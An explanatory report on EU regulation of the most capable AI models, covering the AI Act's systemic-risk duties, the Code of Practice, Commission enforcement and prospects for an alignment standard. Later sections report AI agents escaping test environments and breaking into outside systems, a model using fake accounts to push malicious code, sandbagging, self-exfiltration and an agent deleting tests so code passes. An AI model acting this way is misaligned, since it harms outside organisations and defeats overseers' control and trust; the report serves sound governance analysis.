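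Many notified bodies were slow to qualify under the new medical device rules, and some never did. By late 2022 the EU had only 36, down from about 80 under the old rules a decade earlier. They had received about 8,000 applications and issued about 2,000 certificates, and an assessment usually took more than a year. Hospitals and doctors feared that manufacturers would withdraw useful devices, particularly those for rare conditions. In 2023 legislators let manufacturers keep selling many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the rules. Legislators have also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules before they applied.

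The United States has a stricter system. The FDA requires approval before sale and never approved PIP's silicone implants. But from 1992 to 2006 it also kept every other manufacturer's silicone implants off the general market, allowing them only in clinical trials. The two companies whose implants it approved in 2006 had been selling silicone implants in France since 2001, with few reported ruptures. An approval based on good samples also wouldn't necessarily stop a company from changing the gel afterwards.

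For most goods, the European system looks reasonable. Engineers know how toy wheels and lift doors fail, a manufacturer can enter a market of 450 million people with a single assessment, and serious scandals are uncommon relative to the number of products. But low accident figures are not fully reliable evidence of safety, since the reported rupture rate for PIP breast implants also looked normal.

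Once Afssaps had proof, it acted quickly. It banned the implants 13 days after the inspection began and alerted other countries the next day. A provider could withdraw a hosted AI system even faster, and removing it would not require surgery, as removing an implant does. Recall is much harder if the provider has let customers download the model, and it doesn't help people whose applications the system has already rejected.

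## What must developers of the most capable models do instead?

An AI agent that writes software for days without supervision usually needs no CE mark, but the model inside it probably falls under Articles 51 to 56 of the AI Act, which regulate general-purpose models whatever customers use them for. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They don't need anyone's approval before releasing a model, and it gets no CE mark or certificate from a notified body.

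### Which models count

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The main test is how much computation went into training. The law presumes a model has these capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers), according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

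A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need about 1.2 × 10^25, and the presumption would apply.

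Developers can estimate this figure before training starts, which is convenient for regulators, but it measures what went into a model rather than what it can do. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the aim is to cover the most advanced models at any given time and those with an equivalent impact. A fixed number will serve that aim less well as computing gets cheaper.

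The experts who drafted the safety rules for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. In a July 2025 statement, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They suggested raising it, taking capabilities into account or giving developers a quick way to contest a model's classification. The Commission can change the threshold, and must do so when technology makes it outdated, but it was still 10^25 in July 2026.

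The threshold could also miss a dangerous model whose developer trained it very efficiently. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the amount of computation, the model's abilities and how many people and businesses use it.

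A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the Article 51 condition, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission may hear about a model well before it is finished. Authorities don't get such early notice of a hiring program that goes through internal control.

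The developer can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, perhaps because inefficient training left it much less capable than rival models. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

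Most companies that adapt someone else's model do not have these duties, because the European Commission treats them as providers of a general-purpose model only in exceptional cases.

### The duties in the Act

Article 53 applies to general-purpose models whether or not they pose systemic risk. Developers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk. Article 54 also normally requires developers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

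For models with systemic risk, the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page lists four more duties:

- Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources.
- Document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
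- Protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55, like the requirements for high-risk systems, does not specify how much testing is enough or which risks are too great.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

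### From framework to risk analysis

Most of the detail comes from the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote it after several rounds of comments from companies, charities and other experts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

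A developer of one of the most capable models starts with a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how the developer will assess and reduce systemic risks. The framework must specify when the developer will run lighter tests during development, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and when it expects future models to reach a higher level of risk. The developer has to approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

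The next step is to identify the risks. The developer draws up its own list, considering public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Whatever else it finds, it must include four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model helps someone to cause an attack or an accident with such materials.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, for example because it is misaligned with what they intend.
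- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each risk, the developer gathers outside information, works out how the harm could come about, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests must bring out what the model can really do. If criminals could get more out of the model by giving it extra tools, the testers must test it with those tools too. They must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate", though a word is much harder for anyone else to check.

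### The developer sets its own limits

The developer then has to decide whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests have underestimated the model or its safeguards fail.

Suppose two companies test their models for cyber offence with the same ten simulated break-ins to company networks. Company A starts its dangerous tier at five successful break-ins and subtracts one as a safety margin. Company B starts at eight and also subtracts one. If each has a model that manages six break-ins, Company A must treat its model as dangerous and apply the safeguards planned for that tier, while Company B can release its equally capable model without them. Both could be following the code, provided they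 can justify their numbers.

The AI Office can question Company B's reasons, and it may well notice that Company A was stricter. But the code contains no common limit for the AI Office to apply. Company B could raise its limit after a model reached it, since the code doesn't expressly forbid this, but it would have to record the change and explain it to the AI Office.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) makes a broader criticism, that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody holds them accountable for it. It proposes a public taxonomy that would make these decisions visible without dictating them. For companies that have signed the code, the criticism goes a little too far. They must justify their acceptance criteria, describe how they decided to go ahead with a model, and keep a record of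 key decisions. But most of these obligations are to the AI Office, and companies have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A public taxonomy would therefore mainly help outside researchers, who can't easily compare one company's limits with another's.

There is also a case for letting developers set the limits, at least for now. Nobody knows how many simulated break-ins indicate a real danger, so a number in the code would be partly a guess and could be out of date within months.

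If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it and repeat the assessment before proceeding. This may mean delaying or restricting the release, or withdrawing a model already in use. This is a real commitment, but how strict it is depends on limits the developer chose.

### Safeguards and reports

The developer can choose its safety measures, such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users ask for, or giving access only to vetted customers at first. These measures must still work when people try to get around them. If the developer lets people download the model, monitoring no longer works, so the developer needs safeguards that don't depend on it.

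Developers must protect the model from theft and leaks. They must at least plan for about ten professional hackers working together for several months with up to €1 million. They must also plan for insiders, including the model itself, which might try to copy itself out of the company's computers. The code does not name foreign intelligence services, but developers must also plan for any other attackers they expect. The security commitment does not apply if people can already download a more capable model, because a thief would have little to gain.

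The developer submits the results to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report must explain in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. It must include all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each evaluation so that officials can see what the model did. It must also describe how the developer intends the model to behave and expects to develop it over the next six months.

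The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. People could therefore be using a model for three weeks before officials see the full report. Even when the report arrives on time, the developer can release the model without waiting for officials to read it.

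After release, the developer must keep monitoring the model and update the report if something undermines the report's reasoning. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. If a planned change makes an update necessary, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The code requires more frequent reassessment than the high-risk rules.

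A developer must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which the model copies itself to an outside system, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident.

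The code also includes a commitment on who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. The simplest way to meet it is to have a board committee oversee the risk and a senior executive monitor it. That executive should not also run research or product development, because the head of a product team has a reason to accept a risk that would otherwise delay a launch. Companies evidently found this part of the code hard to interpret. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, gives them a detailed checklist and compares the arrangements with those in other safety-critical industries.

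The rules are less clear about a model that a company never sells. The European Commission considers internal use covered if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that only helps a company's own researchers build the next model might meet neither condition. A company that has signed the code must still take models it is developing or using into account in its framework, but the full assessment has a fixed deadline only when a model is about to go on the market.

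### Outside evaluators

The code also requires independent external evaluators to test the model, which Article 55 does not mention. The evaluators need access to the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible where appropriate, and enough time. Twenty business days is enough for most evaluations.

An external evaluator under the code tests the model itself, unlike a notified body that audits a quality system, as TÜV Rheinland did at PIP. The code's definition of independence excludes anyone who depends financially on the developer, which could rule out an evaluator that earns most of its income from one company. But the developer selects the evaluators, and they don't approve or reject the model. The developer must include any available reports from them in the Model Report, subject to confidentiality, and explain whether their input affected its decision.

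The external evaluation requirement has two exceptions. A developer can proceed without external evaluators if it searched early and could not find qualified ones, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also skip external evaluation if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model. This means the new model must show no material increase in risk and score no higher on relevant capability tests, apart from negligible or minor differences.

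The earlier model used as the reference may never have gone through the code's assessment, because any model released before the code's safety chapter qualifies if there are no reasonable grounds to think it unsafe. This mostly helps developers of smaller or cheaper models, since a new flagship model will usually score higher than its predecessors.

The developer must also give some outside researchers free access after release. It can't use their test results to train the model or retaliate against them for publishing, provided they follow certain rules. It can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. These researchers could report problems that a paid assessor missed, as the surgeon in Marseille did with the PIP implants.

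### Who has signed

The European Commission announced 26 early signatories on 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI (Euronews, 2025). By September 2026, the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including those five companies and Anthropic.

| Position in September 2026 | Developers |
|---|---|
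| Signed the whole code | 21 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused to sign | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba and DeepSeek, among others |

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that most of the relevant providers have signed. This is a better indication of coverage than the number of signatories, because companies without a model that poses systemic risk can sign too.

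xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, announced its partial signature in July 2025. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that companies which decline to sign miss out on the legal certainty that signatories get. xAI therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). The complaint about scope has some merit, since the Act's articles do not mention external evaluators or board committees. But the code is optional, and Meta can propose other ways to comply.

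Refusing to sign does not exempt Meta from the Act. Developers that don't follow the code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. They have more freedom this way, but must persuade officials that each method is good enough without a ready-made document to cite. The same applies to Alibaba and DeepSeek if they offer models with systemic risk in the EU.

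### The two regimes compared

The table compares the rules for high-risk systems with those for models with systemic risk.

| | High-risk AI system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Object assessed | A system with a particular intended purpose, and the provider's quality management | A model and its different versions, whatever their purpose, and the provider's risk management |
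| Timing | Before sale, and again after a substantial modification | During development, fully before release, and regularly afterwards |
| Assessor | The provider, or in some cases a notified body | The provider, usually with external evaluators if it follows the code |
| Requirement | Articles 8 to 15 and 17 | Articles 53 and 55 |
| Document produced | Technical documentation, declaration of conformity, sometimes a certificate | Technical documentation, plus a framework and Model Report under the code |
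| Legal effect | CE mark, and a presumption of conformity if the provider follows cited standards | No CE mark or certificate, and no presumption of conformity from the code |
| Maximum fine for most breaches | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (lower for small companies) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Other sanctions | Authorities can restrict, withdraw or recall the system | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

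A model with systemic risk does not get the formal mark that a high-risk system gets, but the AI Office receives a detailed report on it if the developer has signed the code. The report is probably more useful than the mark for learning whether an AI system is aligned, because it has to cover loss of control and include examples of the model's behaviour. An outsider may never look at the evidence behind the mark.

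A company can be subject to both regimes. If a model developer builds a hiring tool on its own model, the model needs the risk assessment described here, and the tool will need a CE mark once the high-risk rules apply. Neither procedure replaces the other. The Model Report deals with large-scale risks, so it might contain nothing about whether the tool treats older applicants fairly.

### The code is weaker than a standard in law

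The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance. Following a cited harmonised standard gives a provider more than this, because it brings a presumption of conformity, which the Commission describes as unique to such standards.

Suppose the AI Office thinks a developer's cyber test was too easy. If a cited standard had prescribed that test, the burden of proof would be on the AI Office. The code gives no such protection, so the developer has to defend the test as state of the art, and the AI Office is free to disagree. In practice, the Commission would find it awkward to punish a company for doing exactly what an adequate code asks. But the code leaves so much to the developer's judgment that the two sides could easily disagree about whether the developer followed it.

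The Digital Omnibus removed a way to give the code more legal force. Under the original Article 56(6), the Commission could approve a code through an implementing act, a binding decision that would give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Since July 2026, the Commission only assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking the Board's opinion into account, and publishes its assessment. The European Union said formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity.

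Article 55(2) still refers to developers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the amendment removed the procedure for approving one. A developer could in theory dispute whether the present code qualifies. But the explanation in the Omnibus makes clear that legislators want developers to be able to rely on a code assessed as adequate, so a court would probably accept that.

The code's weaker status has some advantages. It took nine months to write, whereas the Commission cited EN 18286 almost three and a half years after its first request for AI standards. The code is free to read. The AI Office can reject an outdated test without first showing that an official standard is defective. Its drafters recommended reviewing the code about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

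### Standards for models

The two regimes could become more alike. Article 40 allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, and under Article 55(2) such a standard would give a presumption of conformity for the duties it covers. Article 55(2) also lets developers rely on a code only "until a harmonised standard is published", so the legislators apparently saw the code as temporary.

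So far the Commission has not hurried to replace the code. The standards it had requested by May 2026 all concerned high-risk systems. According to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, the Commission decided to test the code before starting work on standards for models. It is unclear whether the Commission has requested such standards since. The Omnibus obliges it to request more standards, but only to help companies that must comply with both the high-risk rules and other product laws.

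If the Commission requested a standard for models in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first standard would take legal effect in mid-2030. Committees might work faster if they started from the code, but they would also have to agree on matters the code leaves open, such as common limits for dangerous capabilities. A standard that again required each developer to choose and justify its own limits would give developers more legal protection without making the models safer.

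The Commission can't easily avoid the wait by writing common specifications itself. Article 41 allows them for general-purpose models too, but only after a request for a standard has failed, and the Commission has postponed that request.

Even a cited standard for general-purpose models would not lead to a CE mark, because the conformity assessment procedures in Article 43 cover only high-risk AI systems. Legislators would have to amend the Act to allow these models to be certified before release.

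## How does the Commission check these developers?

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. The Commission can also order changes or impose fines. By early December, it had sent requests for information and was reportedly preparing its first formal cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic. Both cases concern AI agents that broke out of their developers' tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to a model that is still being tested.

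### From questions to fines

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation a developer must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk without suspecting a breach, most likely after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office.

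Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to meet its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised serious and well-supported concerns, so the Commission must be able to run a convincing evaluation. Article 93 doesn't set this condition for a withdrawal, though a court would presumably expect strong evidence for one. A developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

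Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or fails to carry out a measure. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, so a developer with annual sales of €20 billion could in theory pay €600 million for a misleading answer about its tests, even if its model were harmless. When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the developer made under the Code of Practice.

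In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens a case. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests, at first sight, that the developer has broken the law. This is the closest the Commission comes to a veto over a release, but it has to suspect a breach first. A developer might argue that the Commission cannot give itself this power in a procedural regulation, since Article 93 doesn't mention interim measures.

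### How an evaluation runs

The same regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how the Commission gets access to a model and who can test it. Suppose the AI Office doubts the report of Company B from the earlier example, whose model would have reached its dangerous tier with one more simulated break-in.

The Commission first adopts a decision that specifies what access it needs and by when. It can set minimum speeds for the model's responses so that the developer can't slow down the tests. It can ask for access through a software interface like the one business customers use. It can also ask for the source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters), the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and alter its internal state while it is working. The access can match or exceed what the developer's own employees have. With it, testers could remove the safeguards, give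 the model better hacking tools and repeat the break-ins many times.

The Commission can also make Company B switch off any logging of what the testers do, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation. Unlike PIP, the breast implant manufacturer, Company B can't prepare for each check in advance. It will know that an evaluation is under way, but without logs it can't easily see which tests the Commission uses or train its next model to pass them.

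The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can take them directly from the Scientific Panel, choose them from a list it draws up after an open call, or hire them through public procurement. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the previous twelve months. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

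A recent contract with a developer does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would exclude many of the people who know best how to test these models, because they have done so for the developers. Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the panel, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI. Still, the Commission, not the developer, picks the assessor here.

The regulation sets no pass mark for an evaluation, does not require the Commission to publish the results, and provides no document for a developer whose model did well.

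### Who would run the tests

It is unclear how many of the AI Office's staff can test the most capable models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying AI systems, would be the office's Lead Scientific Adviser and would support its model testing. His appointment suggests that the office intends to do some of the technical work itself, though one senior appointment does not give it a full testing team.

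The Commission appointed the Scientific Panel's 60 members in June 2026 for two years. It says most of them work in academia, so the panel is presumably not their only job. They include Abate, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the code's safety chapter. The panel also advises the AI Office on testing methods. At its meeting on 23 November, it was still deciding what to do first on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

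Three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, think the EU needs much more capacity. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their open letter to EU leaders, in which they argue that the strictest duties rest on developers' own declarations and that the EU should be able to verify claims about computation and test results. If Company B's figures were wrong and the external evaluators it selected missed the error, the AI Office would probably have to repeat the tests to find it.

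The AI Office also relies on tips. It has set up a secure tool for whistleblowers who work with AI developers, and a separate channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. Tips exposed the PIP fraud, so these channels could be as useful as the evaluations. An engineer who knows that a developer left a bad result out of its Model Report could tell the AI Office which test to repeat.

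### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Each was titled "Simple request for information", which he thinks understated it. He had found the AI Office very cooperative until then, but now it expected developers to have checked whether their models pose systemic risk, prepared their documentation, appointed a representative in the EU, and either signed the code or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

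Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, later said that the first requests had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the security questions included whether the models run in environments they cannot break out of. By then, models from two of the leading developers had already broken out of their environments.

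### Two escapes

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained access to three outside organisations.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body that Bengio co-chairs, examined the OpenAI case. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says the case combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's first, more mundane explanation is that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. If the panel is right,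 the AI Office's first big case is partly about alignment, although the Act's wording will push the case towards questions about risk assessment and security.

Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin reports, citing Euronews.

On 9 October the Commission's Scientific Panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen to discuss the incidents, whether people can still monitor new models, and whether AI could soon improve itself. The panel then contributed questions to the requests. The Commission asked both companies about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. According to an article in Rapporteur that Uuk summarises, it also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

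On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had therefore not announced an evaluation of either company's models.

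If the Commission opens proceedings and finds evidence of a breach, it must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's full file, under strict confidentiality terms. A fine before 2027 is therefore very unlikely.

### Does the Act cover models under test?

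Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discussed whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. On 9 October, Virkkunen had called the existing rules adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Some legal experts think the research exemption puts testing outside the Commission's authority.

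The plainer text supports the companies. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release. A model goes on the market when its developer first supplies it in the EU for distribution or use, as part of a business. A developer that runs a model on its own computers to test its abilities has not supplied it to anyone, and the agent's escape does not change that.

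There is also a practical argument for this reading. Developers run dangerous tests to find out what their models might do, and if a bad result could lead to a fine, they would have less reason to look hard or to disclose what they found. But this is a much stronger reason to protect the test than to excuse a badly secured test environment, because the owners of the systems that the agents broke into never agreed to take part.

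The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. If nothing before release counted, the reference to development would have little effect. Developers may also have to notify the Commission about a model before they finish training it, so at least one duty clearly starts before release. The power to order interim measures also suggests that the Act applies before release, since the Commission could hardly keep an unreleased model off the market otherwise. However, that power comes from a regulation the Commission wrote itself, and the Commission cannot extend a law that the Parliament and the Council adopted.

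One could also argue that the exemption in Article 2(8) does not apply, because it excludes testing in real-world conditions and Hugging Face's servers are part of the real world. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI planned this one. A court might not accept that an accident turned a laboratory test into a real-world trial.

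The outcome could depend on what else the developer did with the model. There are three possibilities:

- **The model was already on sale in the EU.** Its developer had a continuing duty to manage its systemic risks, and the Commission's guidelines treat later development by the same company as part of the same model's life. The Commission would have a strong case.
- **The model went on sale after the escape.** The Commission could ask whether the developer took the escape into account in its risk assessment before release. It would have more difficulty penalising the escape itself.
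- **The model never went on sale.** The Commission would have to rely mostly on the word "development" in Article 55, and would probably lose.

The reported plans fit the first two possibilities better than the third. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then accuse the companies of poor risk management and cite the break-ins as evidence.

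Even if the Act applies, the companies may have other defences. A systemic risk has to have a significant effect on the EU market, which may be why the Commission asked whether the incidents had affected the EU. According to the open letter, the agents attacked European computer systems, but if the damage was small or mostly elsewhere, a developer could argue that the risk was not systemic under the Act. Timing could also matter, because OpenAI disclosed its incident in July and Article 101 has applied only since 2 August. The duties have applied for a year longer, so the Commission could answer that a poor risk assessment which continued into August was still a breach.

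Both companies have signed the Code of Practice, which partly covers models still in development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the reach of the Act. If the companies win this argument, the Commission will have little power over a model that a company keeps for its own research, however capable the model is.

### What a decision can establish

The Commission's powers are designed for finding breaches and reducing risks. The table lists what each possible step would establish about a model.

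| Step | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Request for information | The Commission has questions |
| Evaluation without further action | The tests did not lead the Commission to demand anything |
| Interim measure | There is an apparent breach and an urgent danger |
| Binding commitments | The developer has promised specific safeguards, and the Commission sees no further grounds for action |
| Fine | The developer broke a rule, which may concern only paperwork |
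| Closure of proceedings | There are no grounds for a fine |
| Acceptance that a model poses no systemic risk | The strictest duties do not apply to the model |

None of these decisions is a finding that a model is safe. The Commission closes a case when it finds no grounds for a fine, which can happen for reasons unrelated to the model's behaviour, though a developer might present the closure as a clearance. If the Commission closed the OpenAI case because the research exemption applied, the decision would be no evidence either way about whether OpenAI's agents are aligned. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its commitments or gave incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

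Silence from the Commission is even weaker evidence. The Commission has five years to fine a developer for a breach, and each request for information restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years. If a developer has heard nothing for two years, it may have an excellent safety record, or the AI Office may have been busy with other companies.

Binding commitments come closer to approval, because the Commission has to consider whether the promised safeguards deal with the risk. For example, if the Commission accepted a promise from OpenAI to run all its cyber tests on computers with no internet connection, it would be endorsing a way to contain the agents, but the agents could still have the goals that led them to attack Hugging Face.

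In the last decision in the table, the Commission exempts a model despite the amount of computation used to train it. This is the only decision in which the Commission agrees that a model lacks a certain kind of danger. A badly misaligned model can still qualify for the exemption if it is too weak to do large-scale harm.

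## Could alignment be written into a standard and tested?

The EU AI Act already mentions alignment, but only in an explanatory passage called a recital. Recital 110 lists dangers that international discussions have identified in the most capable models, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" (European Commission, *Recital 110*). Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties, and this one contains no measure of how well aligned a model should be.

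The Code of Practice has more detail. In an appendix, Samwald and colleagues list sources of systemic risk that developers have to take into account, including a model's "propensities", meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. These propensities include misalignment with human intent or values, a tendency to deceive people, lawlessness, harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, and collusion with other AI systems.

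This appendix could supply the list of topics for an alignment standard, but it sets no pass mark. Developers must base the code's risk tiers on capabilities and may add propensities. A developer could therefore set a limit on how good its model is at hacking without setting one on how inclined the model is to hack people without permission. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers developers a template with sample tiers. One describes a model that can carry out state-level cyberattacks by itself at no more than the cost of human specialists. METR adds that the code does not prescribe this wording and that developers can change it.

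A standard for alignment, like any performance standard, would need a defined property, a test that any laboratory can repeat, good reason to think the test measures that property, an acceptance limit, and grounds for expecting the result to hold in use and after changes to the product. The cylinder test for toys meets all of these requirements.

### Defining the property

An assessor needs a more exact definition of alignment than doing what developers and users legitimately intend, because people rarely state their intentions in full. If a programmer tells an agent to make a program pass its tests and the agent deletes the tests, everyone will agree that the programmer meant something else. But if the agent upgrades another team's software because the program needs the newer version, two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether the programmer intended that.

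A standard could require the developer to describe how the system should behave, and the assessor could test the system against that description. Developers that follow the code already include such a description in their Model Reports. But a vaguer description would be easier to meet, so the standard would also need to set minimum contents, such as a list of actions the system must never take without permission.

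Some incidents from 2026 show how hard it can be to classify a failure as misalignment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Whether this counts as misalignment depends on how much the models should have inferred from what they saw. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that the company told Congress such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later backed away from that position. If a developer with all the transcripts can change its position, independent assessors will probably also disagree about such cases.

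Another incident is easier to judge. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer into approving malicious code. The exercise had an intended scope, so the investigators could count the violations without first determining the model's goals.

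### Repeating the test

Repeatability is probably the easiest requirement to meet. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, but an assessor can fix the version, instructions and settings, run the test many times and report a rate. For example, Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 21% of AISI's 43 runs. The 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%, and more runs would narrow it.

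Publishing the test causes more trouble for AI than for toys. A toy manufacturer that knows the size of the test cylinder can only respond by making its wheels bigger, which is the purpose of the standard. But an AI developer can train its model to answer the published questions without changing anything else about it. Published questions also tend to end up in training data, even if nobody means to cheat.

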